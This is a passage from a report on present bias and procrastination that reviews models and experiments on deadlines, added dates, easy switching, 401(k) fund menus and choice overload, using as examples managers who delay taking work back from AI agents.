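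A person with several such projects is more likely to finish some of them. O'Donoghue and Rabin had earlier conjectured that busy people procrastinate less, and here they prove a version of this for identical projects that a person must work on one stage at a time. Suppose the manager wants to take back refunds in three separate shops, each needing twenty hours of training and then forty hours of procedures. A week's delay holds up every shop he still has to deal with, so he finishes the first two. When only the third is left, he trains its staff and stops. The number of projects he leaves unfinished is the same however many he begins with.

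### Choosing a route step by step

Work often has more than two stages and more than one route through them. Kleinberg and Oren's model can describe such cases. In it, a naive person replans her route after every step.

In the version with a reward, she may also give up. The reward always lies in the future, so she counts it at β times its value, and she quits when even the best remaining route seems to take more effort than that. Kleinberg and Oren give an example with a reward of 7 and two steps that take 1 and 4 units of effort. With a β of one half, she halves the effort of the second step, so the project at first seems to take 1 + 2 = 3 units for a reward of 3.5, and she begins. After the first step, the remaining 4 units count in full and exceed 3.5, so she quits. She has decided against finishing, unlike the manager who keeps meaning to write his procedures.

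Removing an option can prevent this. In another example, a student has three weeks to complete two projects. A week with no project takes 1 unit of effort, a week with one project takes 4, and a week with both takes 9. Passing the course is worth 16, and the student's β is one half.

- In week one, she plans one project for each of the two remaining weeks. This feels like 1 + 4 = 5 units, against 6 for leaving both to the last week.
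- In week two, doing one project now and one later feels like 4 + 2 = 6 units. Leaving both to the last week feels like 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, so she does neither.
- In week three, both projects together would take 9 units, and passing feels worth only 8. She drops the course.

If the instructor requires one project by the end of week two, the student can no longer leave both to the last week. She does one project in week two, because 6 is less than 8, and the other in week three. She passes with 9 units of effort in total, although the deadline only removed one of her options.

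An option can be useful to a person even if she never takes it. Suppose a manager with a β of one half must first spend 4 units of effort on preparation. She can then take back a job in one hard week of 11, or over two easier weeks of 5 and 9. Success is worth 20, which feels like 10. She begins because the plan with the hard week feels like 4 + 5.5 = 9.5 units. When the hard week arrives, 11 is too much, but the easier weeks feel like 5 + 4.5 = 9.5, so she takes them and finishes. Without the option of the hard week, the work would have felt like 4 + 7 = 11 units at the start, and she would not have begun. Kleinberg and Oren compare such a person to someone who takes up the violin expecting to become a concert performer and ends up a contented amateur.

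*Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* adds the requirement that the person complete particular important tasks on the way to the goal. A planner must therefore find a route that includes those tasks and that the person will finish.

Dividing a job can also help without removing any option. Kleinberg and Oren calculate how many people would finish if β were spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a job takes 12 units of effort for a reward of 16, only the one person in four with a β of at least 0.75 would do it in one piece. With a first step of 4 and a second of 8, half would finish, and nobody would begin and then quit. With four well-chosen steps, 71 percent would finish. With two equal steps of 6, only 40 percent would, because the larger first step would deter more people. O'Donoghue and Rabin favour equal stages because in their model a person can always wait. In Kleinberg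 and Oren's model, she must take the next step or quit, and a small first step persuades more people to begin.

Waiting does the most damage when a job gets harder with time. Taking work back may get harder as the people who used to do it leave or forget how. Suppose a person's β is one half, and the job takes 1 unit of effort today and 90 percent more each day. Tomorrow's 1.9 units feel like 0.95, less than today's 1, so she waits, and she makes the same choice every day. If she has to finish ten days later, the job takes her 613 units. According to Kleinberg and Oren, a naive person can spend an enormous multiple of the necessary effort only on a project that contains a long series of such chances to put off finishing.

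These results assume that β never changes. *Procrastination with Variable Present Bias* (Gravin, Immorlica and colleagues, 2016) lets it vary at random from day to day. In the paper's examples, a person has no present bias on one day in three, and on other days she counts immediate effort at three times its size. If the job stays equally hard, she waits two days on average. But if the effort doubles every day, the average effort still grows exponentially with the time available, because the chance that she is still waiting falls by only a third each day.

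The refund manager's job does not get harder, so a week of milder present bias would end his delay, just as a quiet week would. His β would have to rise above 0.90 with A in place, compared with 0.87 without it. The quick fix would then make his wait for B longer, but not endless.

The newest work, Akagi and Kurashima's *Delta Matters* (2026), studies when a naive person would give up partway through a goal approached gradually, such as thirty hours of exercise in a month. Earlier studies of this kind set δ to 1 for simplicity, but Akagi and Kurashima find that its value matters. For each value of δ there is a cut-off for β. A person above the cut-off either finishes or never starts, while anyone below it would quit midway under some combination of goal and reward. Lower values of δ generally raise the cut-off, although without present bias nobody quits midway at any δ. If doing twice as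 much in a day takes four times the effort, their formulas put the cut-off between 0.50 and 0.71 when δ is 1, and between 0.53 and 0.72 when δ is 0.9. They cite field estimates of β from about 0.5 to 0.9, so real people could fall on either side of the cut-off.

Akagi and Kurashima also find that a person can do more work for an unreachable goal than for one she achieves. She works towards it for a while because she expects to reach it, then gives up without the reward. The effect is strongest when β is low and δ is high. They warn that repeated failures could damage her confidence and her trust in whoever set the goal. In a related model from 2025, which treats time as continuous and uses a different discount formula, unreachable goals never help. It is unclear why the results differ. The extra work has value only if partial progress does. A manager who set out to take back refunds in ten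 shops and gave up after six would still have six shops where people decide the claims, but one who gave up partway through training staff for a single shop would have no such shop.

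## Extra dates and easy reversal

A supplier might tell the head of customer service that he can take refund decisions back from the AI at any time. This promise gives him more dates on which he can take them back, but no new ways to do it. In the menu model, the harmful option looked attractive enough to replace a person's earlier plan. An added date can do similar harm, even if the person never acts on it.

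### An extra date that goes unused

Freeman (2021), in *Revealing Naïveté and Sophistication from Procrastination and Preproperation*, considers a person who must do a task exactly once. She knows which days are available and how much work the task will take on each, but she has no way to commit herself other than by doing it. Freeman proves that giving her an extra available date that she doesn't use can make her finish later if she is naive and earlier if she is sophisticated.

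Suppose the task takes 16 chores if she works on day 1, 20 on day 2 and 25 on day 3. Her β is 0.7, and ordinary discounting is too small to matter over three days.

If she can work only on day 1 or day 3, she compares 16 chores today with 25 that feel like 17.5, and she works on day 1. Now suppose she can also work on day 2, when there are 20 chores. On day 1 those feel like only 14, so if she is naive, she waits, intending to do them the next day. When day 2 comes, the 20 chores count in full, while the 25 on day 3 feel like 17.5, so she waits again. She ends up doing 25 chores, nine more than if day 2 had not been available.

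A sophisticated person knows on day 1 that if she waits, she will not work on day 2 either. She would then have to do 25 chores on day 3, so she still works on day 1.

| Days on which she can work | Naive person | Sophisticated person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Day 2, 20 chores | Day 2, 20 chores |
| 1 and 3 | Day 1, 16 chores | Day 1, 16 chores |
| 2 and 3 | Day 3, 25 chores | Day 3, 25 chores |
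| 1, 2 and 3 | Day 3, 25 chores | Day 1, 16 chores |

The option of working on day 2 harms a naive person only if her β is between 0.64 and 0.8. With a lower β, she would wait for day 3 even without that option, and with a higher one she would work on day 1 either way. The option can also harm someone who is only partly naive. If her β is 0.7, any β̂ above 0.8 is enough, because she then expects to prefer 20 chores on day 2 to 25 on day 3.

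Freeman calls this a doing-it-later reversal: a person finishes later because of an added date on which she does not do the task. The opposite is a doing-it-earlier reversal, which the sophisticated person in the table shows. If she can work only on day 1 or day 2, she waits until day 2 and does 20 chores. If day 3 is also available, she works on day 1, because she knows that on day 2 she would put the job off again. *Revealing Sophistication and Naïveté from Procrastination* (Freeman, 2016), an earlier version of the same work, gives the example of a professor who moves an assignment's deadline from the start of the exam period to the end. A naive student starts later, expecting to use the extra time well. A more sophisticated student may finish sooner than she would have without the extension, because she foresees that she would otherwise be writing the assignment just before an important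 exam.

The general proof does not assume β or any other discounting formula. A fully naive person assumes she will keep to whichever future date looks best to her today, so one more future date can make waiting look better but never worse. A sophisticated person asks what she would do if she reached the added date with the work unfinished. If she would not work then, the date changes nothing. If she would, she will finish by that date. Adding a date therefore never causes her to finish after it.

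An extra day can still leave her worse off. Suppose she also gets a fourth day, on which the task takes 30 chores. On day 3 she would now put off the 25 chores, since 30 a day later feel like 21. On day 2 she would foresee this and do her 20 chores at once. Knowing that, she waits on day 1, because 20 chores the next day feel like 14. She therefore does 20 chores on day 2, whereas without the fourth day she would have done 16 on day 1. The naive person puts the task off until day 4 and does 30.

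An observer can also use Freeman's result to detect naivety. O'Donoghue and Rabin had warned that we learn little from seeing someone do nothing with a single menu. But if the same person chooses from two sets of dates that differ by one date, a doing-it-later reversal shows that she misjudges her future behaviour. In the model with β and β̂, doing-it-later reversals are possible only if β̂ is above β, and doing-it-earlier reversals only if β̂ is below 1. A partially naive person can show either, depending on the dates.

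Freeman assumes that the person has to finish eventually. The manager of the reporting team never has to change the agent's role, so extra dates can harm her more. Suppose she could change it only today or at a review every thirteen weeks. Waiting for the next review would save her two hours of felt effort, as before, but the lost benefit would feel like 10.4 hours, so she would act today. Because she can in fact act on any Friday, waiting a week feels like losing only 0.8 hours, and she never acts. Even a chance every three weeks would be rare enough to make her act.

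### A four-day experiment

Freeman and Laughren (2024), in *Task completion without commitment*, tested these predictions with a tedious chore. Participants had to transcribe 40 Greek characters without an error, which typically took 75 seconds. The study recruited 101 people at Simon Fraser University in Canada, of whom 82 completed it. They had to log in and do one chore every day from Monday to Thursday, and on one of those days they also had to complete a larger batch. Anyone who met all the requirements received 25 Canadian dollars.

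Participants saw many schedules, each listing two or three days and how many chores the batch would contain if done on that day. For every schedule that included the current day, they answered "today" or "not today". The software had randomly picked one schedule to be carried out but didn't tell them which, so they had a reason to answer every question honestly. Choosing "not today" only committed them to deciding again later.

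The schedules came in groups of four, like the rows of the table above. One schedule in each group included all three days, and the other three each included a different pair of those days. One group used the numbers 16, 20 and 25. In other groups the batch grew faster or more slowly, stayed at 20, or shrank from day to day. Freeman and Laughren compared each participant's answers within a group to see whether an extra date had made her finish later or earlier.

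Most participants wanted to get the work done early. When a schedule offered two days, 78 percent of choices were to work on the first. Even when waiting would have reduced the number of chores, 52 percent of choices were to work immediately, which Freeman and Laughren estimated added about six minutes of effort. These percentages come from the 52 participants whose randomly chosen schedule did not allow them to finish on Monday. The others could leave the experiment by working on the first day, which would have made the later answers unrepresentative.

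Of the 82 participants, 50 were time consistent in every group of schedules that allowed a check, meaning that their preference between any two days did not change as the days approached. Of those 50, 29 chose Monday whenever it was available, however many chores that meant.

Doing-it-later reversals appeared in about 1 percent of the 681 groups of answers, and doing-it-earlier reversals in 8 percent. Random answers would have produced 10 percent and 25 percent, respectively. Freeman and Laughren fitted the standard formula to the two-day choices and estimated a β of 1.54 (95 percent confidence interval 1.11 to 1.96). A β above 1 means giving extra weight to the future, the opposite of present bias. They warn against relying on the exact figure, partly because they assumed that each additional chore is equally unpleasant.

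If many naive procrastinators had taken part, the schedules could have exposed them. If every chore is equally unpleasant, the 16, 20 and 25 group produces a reversal in any fully naive person with a β between 0.64 and 0.8, and the 18, 20 and 22 group does the same for a β between about 0.82 and 0.9. All 82 participants faced both groups. Other groups, which only some participants faced, extended the range down to 0.5 and up to 0.95. Reversals were rare, which suggests that few participants were both present biased about these chores and naive about that bias. This does not refute Freeman's theorem, which predicts reversals only in people whose preferences change over time. Freeman and Laughren say they found too little inconsistency to learn much about naivety.

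The result is puzzling because other experiments with the same Greek transcription task had found present bias. In those, participants divided chores between an earlier and a later date, so they could start at once and still leave most of the work for later. Freeman and Laughren's participants had to do the whole batch on one day. Freeman and Laughren find it most plausible that people had an urge to get tasks started, which they could satisfy here only by completing the whole batch. They rule out the idea that people worked early to avoid further questions. Working on Monday spared a participant up to 19 decisions the next day, while working on Tuesday spared only nine, yet people were slightly more eager to work on Tuesday.

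If many people have such an urge, it counts against this report's theory of procrastination, at least for small jobs. A manager who could take back the final check on refunds in half an hour might just do it. But the experiment's conditions were unusually favourable to action. The participants were students, even a batch of 25 chores took only about half an hour, and delays lasted one or two days. Participants got a reminder email every morning, and because they had to log in anyway, starting the batch took no separate effort. They also had to answer "today" or "not today" each day, and would lose their payment if they never did the work. The manager of the reporting team faces a ten-hour job that she can put off for as long as she likes, and nobody asks her on Friday whether she will do it that day.

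### Weeks instead of days

When people have weeks to act and nobody requires a daily answer, longer deadlines often lead fewer of them to act at all. In *Choice under Conflict* (1992), Tversky and Shafir offered students five dollars to complete and return a long questionnaire. Knowles, Servátka and colleagues (2021) report in *Procrastination and the Non-Monotonic Effect of Deadlines on Task Completion* that 60 percent of students with a five-day deadline returned it, compared with 42 percent of those with three weeks and 25 percent of those with no deadline. Every student with three weeks could have acted within the first five days, so the extra dates only made the task less urgent. Tversky and Shafir did not report when the questionnaires came back or whether anything reminded the students.

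People also put off pleasant things. Shu and Gneezy (2010), in *Procrastination of enjoyable experiences*, gave people café vouchers valid for either three weeks or two months and, in another experiment, cinema vouchers valid for either two weeks or six. In both experiments, people were more likely to use the vouchers that expired sooner. An article in Gift Shop (2009) quotes Shu and Gneezy as saying that people with more time expect to be more likely to act, but are less likely to. The theory of naive procrastination depends on this kind of mistaken forecast.

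Present bias explains the vouchers less well than it explains the questionnaire. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's 1999 model, naive people put off activities that are immediately unpleasant, but do immediately enjoyable ones too soon. A person with present bias should therefore use the café voucher early. She might still delay if she saw the trip as a nuisance or was saving the voucher for a better occasion.

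Returning a product is closer to taking work back from AI, because in both cases a person who does nothing keeps the arrangement she has. In a series of experiments by Janakiraman and Ordóñez (2012), which Knowles and colleagues summarise, people were more likely to return goods they were unhappy with when they had less time to do so. A longer return period, which seems to protect customers better, may lead a customer to keep postponing the return until she ends up keeping the product.

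#### How much is forgetting?

Present bias can explain why people finish later when they have a longer window with a definite end, but it cannot by itself explain why fewer of them finish. Suppose two people have the same β and β̂, but one has three weeks to return a questionnaire and the other has five days. If the first person has done nothing after sixteen days, she also has five days left. If nothing else has changed, she is now as likely to finish as the second person was at the start. Anything she might have done in the first sixteen days can only raise her overall chance of finishing.

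The most obvious possible explanation is forgetting. Taubinsky (2014) modelled people who may fail to think of a task on any given day. Naive people in this model do not expect to forget, so they see no danger in putting the task off. Someone with two days to do it will probably still remember it on the second, but someone with three weeks may plan to do it next weekend and then forget.

Taubinsky tested this by asking people to register for a survey they could complete starting the next day. Some had two days to complete it and others had 21. Without a reminder, 59 percent of the two-day group completed it, but only 42 percent of the 21-day group did. Reminders raised completion to about 74 percent in the two-day group and 73 percent in the 21-day group, so forgetting seems to account for nearly all of the drop in completion that the longer window caused in this experiment.

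That makes the field evidence weaker support for procrastination from present bias, and less relevant to the manager of the reporting team, who gets a reminder every Friday when the agent's report arrives. The refund agent writes to customers, not to the head of customer service, so he might forget about it in a quiet month. Forgetting would add to the delay his present bias already causes.

#### When there is no deadline

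There is usually no deadline for taking work back from AI, so the most relevant comparison is between a long deadline and none. Without a deadline, present bias could lower completion even if people don't forget, because there is no last day on which they must act or give up. The 25 percent return rate in the no-deadline condition of Tversky and Shafir's experiment fits that prediction.

Knowles and colleagues found the opposite. They mailed letters to 3,276 people chosen at random from the New Zealand electoral roll, asking them to take a five-minute online survey. For each completed survey, the researchers gave ten dollars to a charity. A third of the letters set a deadline of about a week, a third set one of about a month, and the rest mentioned no deadline. The letters without a deadline drew the most responses, and those with a one-month deadline drew the fewest.

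Only three very late responses came from New Zealanders without a deadline, and almost half of all responses in the experiment arrived within the first three days. This does not fit the explanation in Taubinsky's model, which had predicted that a deadline of middling length would do worst because people with unlimited time would eventually be reminded of the task and do it. Maroš Servátka, one of the researchers, told the website Third Sector that people seem to have read a letter without a deadline as urgent, while a month's deadline implied that they could wait. On this account, the message a date conveys matters as well as the number of days it allows. "You can take this back at any time" sounds more like the month's deadline than the letter without one, because it also implies that people can wait.

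Other studies of charitable tasks found no effect of deadlines. Damgaard and Gravert (2017) asked previous donors to a Danish charity for another gift, which a sponsor would match if it arrived in time. Some emails allowed three days, some ten and some 34, while separate text messages allowed two, three or 34. Donations did not depend on the length of the window, because people gave promptly or not at all. Karlan and colleagues (2011) found no significant difference between donors who had until the end of October and those who had until the end of December. An earlier laboratory experiment by Knowles and Servátka also found none between deadlines of an hour, a day and a week.

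The size of the task may explain part of the disagreement. Making a donation takes a minute or two and the New Zealand survey took five, so people willing to help could do it as soon as they opened the message. Tversky and Shafir's questionnaire was long, which gave students a reason to keep it for later. The students also kept the five dollars, while the New Zealanders earned money for others. Taking back the refund decisions would take the manager far longer than any of these tasks, so the questionnaire is probably the better guide. But it is a single experiment from 1992, and its details are sparse.

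### Choosing carelessly because the choice can be undone

All the harm so far came after a person had made an arrangement, but easy reversal can also affect which arrangement she makes. Andre, Heidhues and colleagues (2026), in *Procrastination and Competition Failure*, study markets such as internet access, mobile phones and credit cards, where customers choose a provider and can later switch. In their model, a naive customer expects to leave her first provider soon, so she considers what it offers in the next few months and ignores the price after that. When the time comes to switch, she puts it off and spends years paying a price she never seriously considered.

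The later delay works like that of the manager of the reporting team. Suppose that switching takes effort s, that the customer overpays by m each month until she switches, and that she gets a chance to switch every W months. If ordinary discounting is small enough to ignore, she keeps putting it off as long as

(1 − β)s ≥ βmW

This is the menu model's test for a single option, with W months of overpayment in place of one period's benefit. The more often she can switch, the smaller W is, and the larger the overpayment she will tolerate. For example, suppose β is 0.53, an estimate Andre and colleagues take from other research, and the effort is as unpleasant as paying 20 dollars. She then tolerates up to about 18 dollars of overpayment a year if she can switch once a year, and up to about 18 dollars a month, or more than 200 a year, if she can switch every month.

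Andre and colleagues calculate that, with the same β and yearly chances to switch, a customer would fail to make a 20-dollar effort for a lifetime gain worth 950 dollars today. With a β of 0.9, she would still give up a gain worth 218 dollars.

Providers have little reason to lower their long-run prices, because doing so attracts few customers who expect to leave before those prices matter. In the model, being able to switch never makes customers without present bias worse off, but naive customers can pay more than they would if they couldn't switch at all. Making switching easier or allowing it more often can raise prices, because naive customers become more confident that they will leave. The problem often remains when customers are only partially naive, and it can also arise when they overestimate their future memory.

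#### What consumers planned and did

Andre and colleagues checked the two steps of this argument in a survey of 3,449 American consumers. In May 2025, they asked participants about their internet, mobile, video and music subscriptions, and which ones they planned to switch or cancel within two months. Participants had 4.8 contracts on average and planned to leave 9 percent of them, although they thought they could do better on nearly half.

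When Andre and colleagues asked again in July, participants had left only 39 percent of the contracts they had planned to leave. The share ranged from 18 percent for home internet to 47 percent for music services. A Danish study of electricity contracts by Christina Gravert (2025) found a similar gap. Between 9 and 36 percent of customers planned to switch within three months, depending on what the researcher had shown them, and 3 to 4 percent did.

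These figures show that people overestimate how soon they will act, but not why. Some participants may have looked into a better offer and found it not worth taking. Others may have forgotten, since nobody reminded them of their plans. High switching costs are an unlikely explanation, because when asked how much they would pay an agency to handle the whole switch, participants gave a median of 20 dollars for internet contracts and less for the others.

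Andre and colleagues then asked whether participants would hire such an agency immediately, for the fee they had just named plus a fifth of what they would save in the first two months. The researchers calculated that this was a good deal for anyone whose chance of switching unaided was below 80 percent. Given how few switches took place, participants should have accepted the offer for at least 51 percent of the contracts they planned to leave. They accepted it for 23 percent, and they later left 44 percent of the contracts for which they had turned it down.

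Another question asked participants to imagine moving to a new home and making a first choice between two providers of equal quality. One was free for three months and then cost a third more than the other. Of those who could cancel at any time, 52 percent chose the provider with the free months, compared with only 12 percent of those who had to stay for two years. Andre and colleagues had assigned the cancellation terms at random, so the ability to leave must have caused the difference. Many participants explained that they would switch once the discount ended. People who had failed to carry out a planned switch in the survey chose in much the same way.

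Choosing the free months can save money. At a price a third above the other provider's, a customer who gets three months free comes out ahead if she leaves before the end of the first year. If she meant to leave after three months and stayed for nine, she would still save money, but after two years she would have paid the equivalent of 28 months at the cheaper provider's price instead of 24. The survey followed people for only two months, and the choice of provider was hypothetical, so it cannot show how many would lose money this way. It does show that people give much less weight to an arrangement's long-run terms when they believe they can leave it.

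#### A careless start with an AI agent

The head of customer service could make the same mistake when he first hands over the refund decisions. Suppose that before the agent starts work, he can spend eight hours writing clear rules for it, which would save him an hour of corrections every week for as long as the agent does the job. He has to write them now or not at all. As before, his β is 0.7 and his δ is 0.99. If he expected the agent to stay for good, the time saved would feel like 69 hours, so he would write the rules.

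But he has heard that he can take the job back at any time, and he plans to do so in four weeks. Over four weeks the rules would save him less than three hours as he counts them, so he leaves them out. Then he puts off taking the job back, and spends an hour on corrections every week from then on. Andre and colleagues studied subscriptions, not AI agents, so this example extends their argument beyond what they observed. Leaving out the rules is a mistake only because he doesn't take the job back when he planned to.

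## Retirement plans with more funds, and choice overload

Longer deadlines and easier cancellation give people more time to act, but not more things to choose from. The best-known field evidence on longer lists of choices comes from American retirement plans. In a 401(k) plan, an employee pays part of her salary, usually before tax, into investment funds she picks from her employer's list. Many employers also contribute money in proportion to what she pays in, which is called a match.

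### Fewer employees join plans with more funds

*How Much Choice is Too Much?* (Sethi-Iyengar, Huberman and Jiang, 2003, published as a book chapter in 2004) used 2001 records from Vanguard, an investment company that runs retirement plans for employers. The study left out people hired that year, anyone under 18, and anyone earning less than $10,000 or more than $1 million. That left 793,794 employees in 647 plans, which offered between 2 and 59 funds. According to *Offering versus Choice in 401(k) Plans* (Huberman and Jiang, 2006), which used the same records, all of these plans required employees to sign up, so an employee who did nothing stayed out. About 29 percent of the employees were not contributing.

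Participation was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten extra funds on the menu, a difference about as large as the one associated with ten percentage points of employer match. With everything else at its average, the estimated participation rate is 75 percent in a plan with two funds and about 60 percent in a plan with 59.

Sethi-Iyengar and colleagues controlled for each employee's salary, sex, age and years with the employer, and for the wealth of the immediate neighbourhood. For each plan, they controlled for the averages of most of these, the number of employees, the employer's match, and the share of participants who had registered for online access. They also controlled for whether employees could borrow from their savings or invest in the company's own shares.

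But employers chose these menus themselves, so the comparison cannot establish that extra funds kept people out. A firm worried about low participation might have added funds to attract savers, in which case the low participation came first. The comparison could also understate the effect of extra funds, if well-informed employees both demand longer menus and are keener to save.

The records also cover a single year, and Huberman and Jiang point out that they do not show how the menus had changed. The average participant had been with her employer for eleven years. Someone who turned the plan down in 1992 may never have looked at the list her employer offered in 2001.

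Sethi-Iyengar and colleagues did not know exactly how many funds each plan offered, so they counted the funds that at least one participant held. This count could easily be too low in a small plan with few savers. That error would make plans with low participation appear to offer fewer funds, which is the opposite of the pattern they found, so it probably did not create the result.

The evidence for the fitted curve is much weaker at the ends than in the middle. Iyengar and Kamenica (2010), in *Choice Proliferation, Simplicity Seeking, and Asset Allocation*, re-examined the Vanguard records and concluded that the only entry of two funds was apparently a coding error. Without it, the smallest number of funds offered was four. Only 18 of 638 plans offered 30 funds or more. Nine plans in ten had between 6 and 20, and over that range the estimate implies a difference in participation of only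 two or three percentage points.

Nobody appears to have changed the menu for some new employees and not others, which would be needed to find out whether longer menus cause people to stay out of a plan. The closest study, by Donald Keim and Olivia Mitchell, looked at an employer that cut its menu of about 90 funds roughly in half. Squared Away's *401(k) Investment Options* reports that the employees affected ended up with fewer funds, lower fees and less risk, and saved an average of $9,400 over twenty years. But these employees were already saving, and the employer moved anyone who did not pick replacement funds into a fund suited to their age. The study shows that a shorter menu can improve savers' investments, but not that it leads more people to join.

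Having some choice may still be better than having none. *Choice and Other Determinants of Employee Contributions to Defined Contribution Plans*, which uses a 1992 survey, found that employees contributed substantially more when they could choose their investments. This finding and the Vanguard result could both be true, since the Vanguard result comes from comparing shorter lists of funds with longer ones, not choice with no choice.

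### Longer menus and higher participation since then

Retirement plans offer more funds than they did in 2001, yet a larger share of eligible employees now participate. Vanguard's *How America Saves* (2026) puts the average menu at 17.7 funds in 2025, compared with 12.5 in Iyengar and Kamenica's data for 2001, although the two counts use slightly different methods. Over the same period, participation rose from 71 percent to an estimated 83 percent.

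Automatic enrolment puts employees in the plan unless they opt out, so a long menu of funds can't keep them out merely because they put off reading it. At the end of 2025, 61 percent of Vanguard's plans used automatic enrolment. Participation was 94 percent where employers enrolled people automatically and 64 percent where employees had to sign up.

Most savers no longer have to compare funds. Almost every plan offers target-date funds, which hold shares and bonds and shift towards bonds as the saver nears retirement. Two-thirds of participants have all their money in one fund, and for 93 percent of them it is a target-date fund. An employee offered seventeen funds today can therefore choose one and ignore the rest more easily than she could have in 2001.

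In plans that still rely on people to sign up, participation is seven percentage points lower than in the 2001 records. If the 2001 estimate were right, five extra funds would account for about one of those points. The rest may have little to do with fund menus, because the mix of employers has changed. Large plans have been quicker to adopt automatic enrolment, so small plans make up more of those that still require people to sign up.

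### Choice overload

Sethi-Iyengar and colleagues attribute their result to choice overload and do not discuss procrastination. Choice overload means failing to choose, or choosing worse, because comparing many options is hard or unpleasant. An overloaded employee may have no favourite fund and no intention of returning to the list next week.

The idea became famous through an experiment that Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000. They set up a tasting table in Draeger's, an expensive Californian grocery that stocked more than 300 jams. The table sometimes held 6 jams and sometimes 24. According to Collins, in *Not the jam study again*, everyone who stopped received a dollar off any jam of the brand on display. The larger display attracted 60 percent of passers-by and the smaller one 40 percent, but only 3 percent of those who stopped at the larger display bought jam, compared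 with 30 percent at the smaller one. So about 12 of every 100 passers-by bought jam when the display was small, and about 2 when it was large.

Iyengar and Lepper also had people choose one chocolate from either 6 or 30. Those who saw 30 enjoyed choosing more, but they were less satisfied with the chocolate they picked and less likely to buy more. Everyone had to choose immediately, so putting off the choice cannot explain the difference. The jam experiment doesn't rule it out, because its records don't distinguish shoppers who meant to buy jam another day from those who gave up.

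Later researchers had trouble reproducing these results. Benjamin Scheibehenne, Peter Todd and Rainer Greifeneder repeated the jam and chocolate experiments and found no sign that variety put people off. In 2010 they pooled the results of 50 experiments on choice overload and found an average effect of almost exactly zero. Collins thinks the jam story should be retired or at least heavily qualified. A more favourable review, *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice*, describes overload as well replicated, with goods from jellybeans to coffee and with tasks such as writing essays.

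The average effect may be zero because variety does harm in some experiments and good in others. A second meta-analysis, by Alexander Chernev and colleagues in 2015, looked for the conditions under which overload occurs. *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) lists them as the complexity of the options, the difficulty of the decision, how unsure people are of their preferences, and their goal in choosing. Retirement funds seem likely to cause overload on at least the first three counts. They differ in fees, risk and what they invest in, few employees have a settled view on any of these, and a mistake can cost a lot of money.

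The usual test for overload may also miss much of it. *A Better Test of Choice Overload* (2022) explains that researchers normally check whether more people end up with the default, such as buying nothing, when the menu is longer. But a longer menu should also give more people something they like. If 12 percent of passers-by buy from 6 jams, and each further set of 6 has the same independent chance of appealing to them, then 40 percent should buy from 24. If overload cut that to 20 percent, half the sales would be lost, but the usual test would miss the loss because 20 is still more than 12.

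*A Better Test of Choice Overload* examines whether any fixed mixture of tastes could have produced the choices people made from both the smaller and the larger menu. The data came from an experiment with arithmetic tasks, in which the default was always a single plain number. According to *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), the test confirmed that people took the default more often when the menu was larger.

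By this reasoning, the Vanguard result is striking even though the drop was only a couple of percentage points. Each added fund should have attracted a few employees who disliked the others, so participation should have risen slightly as the menu grew. If the extra funds caused participation to fall, they must have discouraged more people than they attracted.

People may also have good reasons to avoid a long menu. *Pandora's Box Reopened* models a person looking for a prize in one of several closed boxes, where opening each box has a cost. With more boxes, there are more places she might search in vain, so she is more likely to walk away without opening any. When there are only a few boxes, adding some can still increase total searching, because the people who start search for longer. The people in this model aren't confused or weak-willed, and those who walk away don't plan to come back.

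### Simpler choices from longer menus

Long menus also affect which option people pick. Iyengar and Kamenica asked passers-by near Columbia University to fill in a short questionnaire, and in return let them pick a gamble from a menu of either 3 or 11. Both menus included an option that paid $5 whichever way a coin fell, while the others paid different amounts for heads and tails. Of the people offered 3 gambles, 16 percent took the certain $5, compared with 63 percent of those offered 11.

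The certain $5 was both the safest and the simplest option, so Iyengar and Kamenica ran a second experiment in which the simplest gamble was the riskiest. It paid $10 on three faces of a die and nothing on the other three, while the other gambles paid various amounts on different faces. Again 16 percent chose the simple gamble from the short menu, and 57 percent from the long one. The longer menu evidently made people more likely to prefer the simple option, even when it was risky.

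O'Donoghue and Rabin's model cannot produce this pattern. In the model, adding an option may lead a person to choose it or to do nothing, but it cannot make her switch between the old options, because it does not change their effort or benefits. The $5 was on both menus, and people switched to it from other gambles. They also had to choose on the spot, so they could not plan to study the gambles later.

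A similar pattern appears in the 401(k) records of 580,855 people who were already saving. For every ten extra funds on the menu, the percentage of their contributions going into stock funds was 3.28 points lower. Iyengar and Kamenica consider this a small change, since the average was 78 percent. They worry more about the roughly 10.5 percent of savers who held no stocks, a figure that was 2.87 points higher for every ten extra funds. They calculate that for a 45-year-old saving $3,000 a year, avoiding stocks until retirement could be as bad as losing $17,000 today.

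Simple funds are harder to identify than simple gambles, and Iyengar and Kamenica admit that they are less certain how to interpret the 401(k) result. They also offer an explanation in which people behave sensibly. A short menu usually contains the products that suit most people, while a long one also has room for niche products, such as a fund that invests only in precious metals. Someone who cannot tell the products apart may be wise to avoid the whole category when the menu is long.

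People who join a plan do not seem to work through the whole list of funds. Huberman and Jiang found that savers typically used three or four funds, however many their employer offered. Of those who had just joined in 2001, 14,588 put everything into one fund. Another 20,268 used between two and five, and about a third of these divided their contributions roughly evenly. Long menus may give little trouble to people who are content with such shortcuts. The employees who wanted to compare every fund properly may be among those who never joined, but savers' records cannot show what they intended.

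### Telling overload from procrastination

The 2001 model can also produce the Vanguard result, for example with a fully naive employee who has the refund manager's preferences, a β of 0.7 and a weekly δ of 0.99. She could join in an hour by picking any ordinary fund, which would be worth two hours a week to her. Or she could study each fund for an hour and then pick the best.

With 4 funds, the careful choice takes four hours and is worth, say, 2.2 hours a week. She values making it today at 148.5 hours and making it next week at 148.2, so she does it today. With 12 funds, the best fund is a little better, so the careful choice is worth 2.5 hours a week, but it takes twelve hours. She values making it today at 161.3 hours and making it next week at 163.2. She values picking any fund today at only 137.6, so each week she leaves the form on her desk and plans to study the funds the next week.

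A colleague might look at the same twelve funds, find them impossible to compare, and put the form in a drawer with no intention of returning to it. Vanguard's records would show no contribution in 2001 for either woman. To distinguish their reasons, a researcher would need to know what each woman intended or change the menu in particular ways.

| What a researcher could look at | If people are procrastinating | If people are overloaded |
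|---|---|---|
| Plans of those who have not joined | They sincerely intend to join soon | They need not have any plan |
| Adding ten funds much like the existing ones | Little effect, unless people feel they must study them all | Fewer people join |
| Adding one clearly better choice that takes hours to arrange | Fewer people join | Little effect |
| Making everyone decide on the spot | A long menu no longer keeps people out | A long menu still does harm |

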